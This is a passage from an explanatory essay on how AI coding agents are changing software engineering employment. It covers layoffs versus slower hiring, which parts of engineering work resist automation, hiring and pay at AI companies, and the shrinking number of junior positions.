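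This is good evidence against taking announcements at face value, but weaker evidence that AI played no part. A company short of money may cut more jobs because it thinks AI can do the work of the people it lays off, and an employer may leave the box blank to avoid bad publicity. In another survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% of executives had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the difference as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI, though workers dismissed because of such beliefs still lose their jobs.

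Layoffs may also be a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. Dismissing staff costs money and loses what they know about the code, so companies tend to hire less instead, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. Anthropic interviewed people at 58 of its business customers, and *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI. Only two described someone losing a job because AI had eliminated the position. Customers of an AI company are hardly typical, but *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a broader McKinsey survey in which 14% of respondents said AI had shrunk their workforce and two thirds reported little or no change. The year before, 32% had expected their workforce to shrink.

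### The case that deciding and delivering resist automation

Narayanan and Kapoor describe an engineer's work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI has compressed the middle layer, but they argue that the outer two resist automation in a way that better models alone won't overcome. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) sets out the three activities they see as the real bottlenecks:

1. deciding and specifying what to build;
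2. checking what is delivered and being accountable for it;
3. understanding the code, the business and the conditions in which the software runs well enough to do the other two.

A faster agent produces the spreadsheet sooner, but someone at the online shop still has to decide whether "orders" includes refunds, take responsibility if the customers' addresses leak, and know why the old code works as it does.

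The argument fits the evidence on bottlenecks, since agents have increased the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that if jobs survive in software, which has few legal barriers to AI, most other professions should be even safer. They are more cautious about individuals, and accept that an engineer's career could be unstable even while overall demand stays healthy.

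### The case that AI will do the rest too

The strongest reply is that deciding and delivering also consist of tasks, and AI has begun to do some of them. At the company that doubled its pull requests, AI reviews more of the changes than people do. In tests, AI reviewers catch many bugs that people miss. By Anthropic's measure, Claude has become much better at coding tasks where the problem is unclear. An agent could also ask the accountant about refunds directly, without the engineer.

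On this view, the lack of mass layoffs so far is little evidence that programmers' jobs are safe. Companies need engineers as long as one essential step requires a person, however much of the other work AI does. Demand for engineers could therefore look healthy until shortly before AI can do that last step.

Accountability protects fewer jobs than it seems to. A court or a customer may insist that a person be responsible for the code, but that person needn't have written or read it, and one person can be responsible for a lot of code. If an engineer with good AI reviewers can take responsibility for work that used to need five people, the occupation will survive with far fewer jobs, unless demand grows fivefold. In the demand formula, a fivefold gain in productivity leaves 55% fewer jobs if the elasticity is 0.5 and five times as many if it is 2.

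The reply is weakest on what AI can already do. Anthropic's measure relies on Claude judging Claude, and when a researcher has chosen a good next step, Claude seldom suggests a better one. Outside tests have also found models weak at work that needs judgement. Understanding of a business is especially hard to test, because much of the relevant knowledge isn't written down.

The disagreement is largely about why the outer layers haven't been automated. If models aren't good enough at judging and understanding, better models will gradually remove that barrier, as they have for coding. If customers, courts and colleagues want a human to decide and answer for the result, better models alone won't change that. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the second reason, but it guarantees only that some people will keep these roles.

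### Hiring and pay at AI companies

Demand for the engineers who build AI shows little sign of falling. On 21 August, OpenAI had 749 open positions, according to FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a tracker of job advertisements. Crane and Soto put OpenAI's staff at about 4,000 in early 2026, so the openings equalled almost a fifth of that number, though not all were in engineering. Some of the engineering advertisements had been up for more than two years, so they may be standing invitations to apply rather than urgent vacancies.

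Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's staff cost it over $100,000 per person per month, or more than $1.2 million a year. An average like this can include shares as well as salaries, and a few very well-paid people can raise it a lot, so a typical engineer may earn much less.

*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* (Liang, 2026) reports that AI companies are also competing for forward deployed engineers, who work with customers to fit AI into their systems. In October, *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic* (Hale, 2026) reported that Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were deploying thousands of them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because these engineers do much of the deciding and delivering. If the companies that sell coding agents could automate that work,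 they would have little reason to hire so many people for it.

The wider job market is weaker. Job advertisements for software developers more than halved between 2022 and 2023. By July 2026, they had been growing faster than those for other occupations for a year, according to the data SIEPR cites. But in November, *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which uses different data covering over 9,000 tech companies worldwide, reported that demand for engineers had stalled. The engineers who build AI tools are doing well, but there are too few of them to make up for this. Even six times the combined staff of the three AI companies would be less than 2% of US coders.

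### Fewer places for beginners

Job prospects for beginners are worsening within AI companies too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) finds that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of the company's hiring as its use of agents has grown. By August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Hiring managers increasingly look for independence and judgement, and put less weight on technical expertise and the ability to write code.

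A fast-growing company can hire more junior staff even as their share of its technical hiring falls. If total technical hiring doubled while the junior share fell from 30% to 20%, junior hiring would rise by a third. At a company with stable staff numbers, the same fall in share would mean a third fewer junior hires.

Beginners suffer most, even though less experienced developers gained most from Copilot in the trials at three companies. Autocomplete made beginners better at small, well-defined tasks, while an agent can do many of those tasks without them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has, but complements the knowledge that comes with experience. Their evidence is only suggestive, because the link between book knowledge and weaker hiring isn't significant once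 they adjust for education.

Junior tasks also trained the people who did them. One company Neely describes decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases with AI. But junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries. A single company can save money this way and later hire experienced people trained elsewhere, but if most companies do it, there will be too few to hire.

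### Why exposed engineers can still be in demand

When two kinds of work depend on each other, more of one makes the other more valuable. In the illustrative formula for finished software, an eightfold increase in AI output raises total output by only 26%, but an extra hour of human effort then adds about 2.5 times as much as before. A company then has good reason to pay more for people who can direct and check agents, even though the agents do most of the work.

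Wilmers and colleagues describe a shortage of human attention at Anthropic, where it has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which is work that AI created.

AI companies can also use an unusually large amount of extra output. The online shop may run out of features worth building, but a company competing to improve its models can use faster engineers to run more experiments. Its elasticity in the demand formula is probably above 1, so higher productivity leads it to hire more people.

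That could change in two ways. Computing power could become the limit on progress, in which case an extra engineer would add little and the company may prefer to spend the money on hardware. Or agents could become good enough at choosing experiments and checking the results, which is the work now in short supply. An extra hour of an engineer's time would then be worth little more than the cost of running an agent to do the same work, and engineers' high pay would give the company a strong reason to switch.
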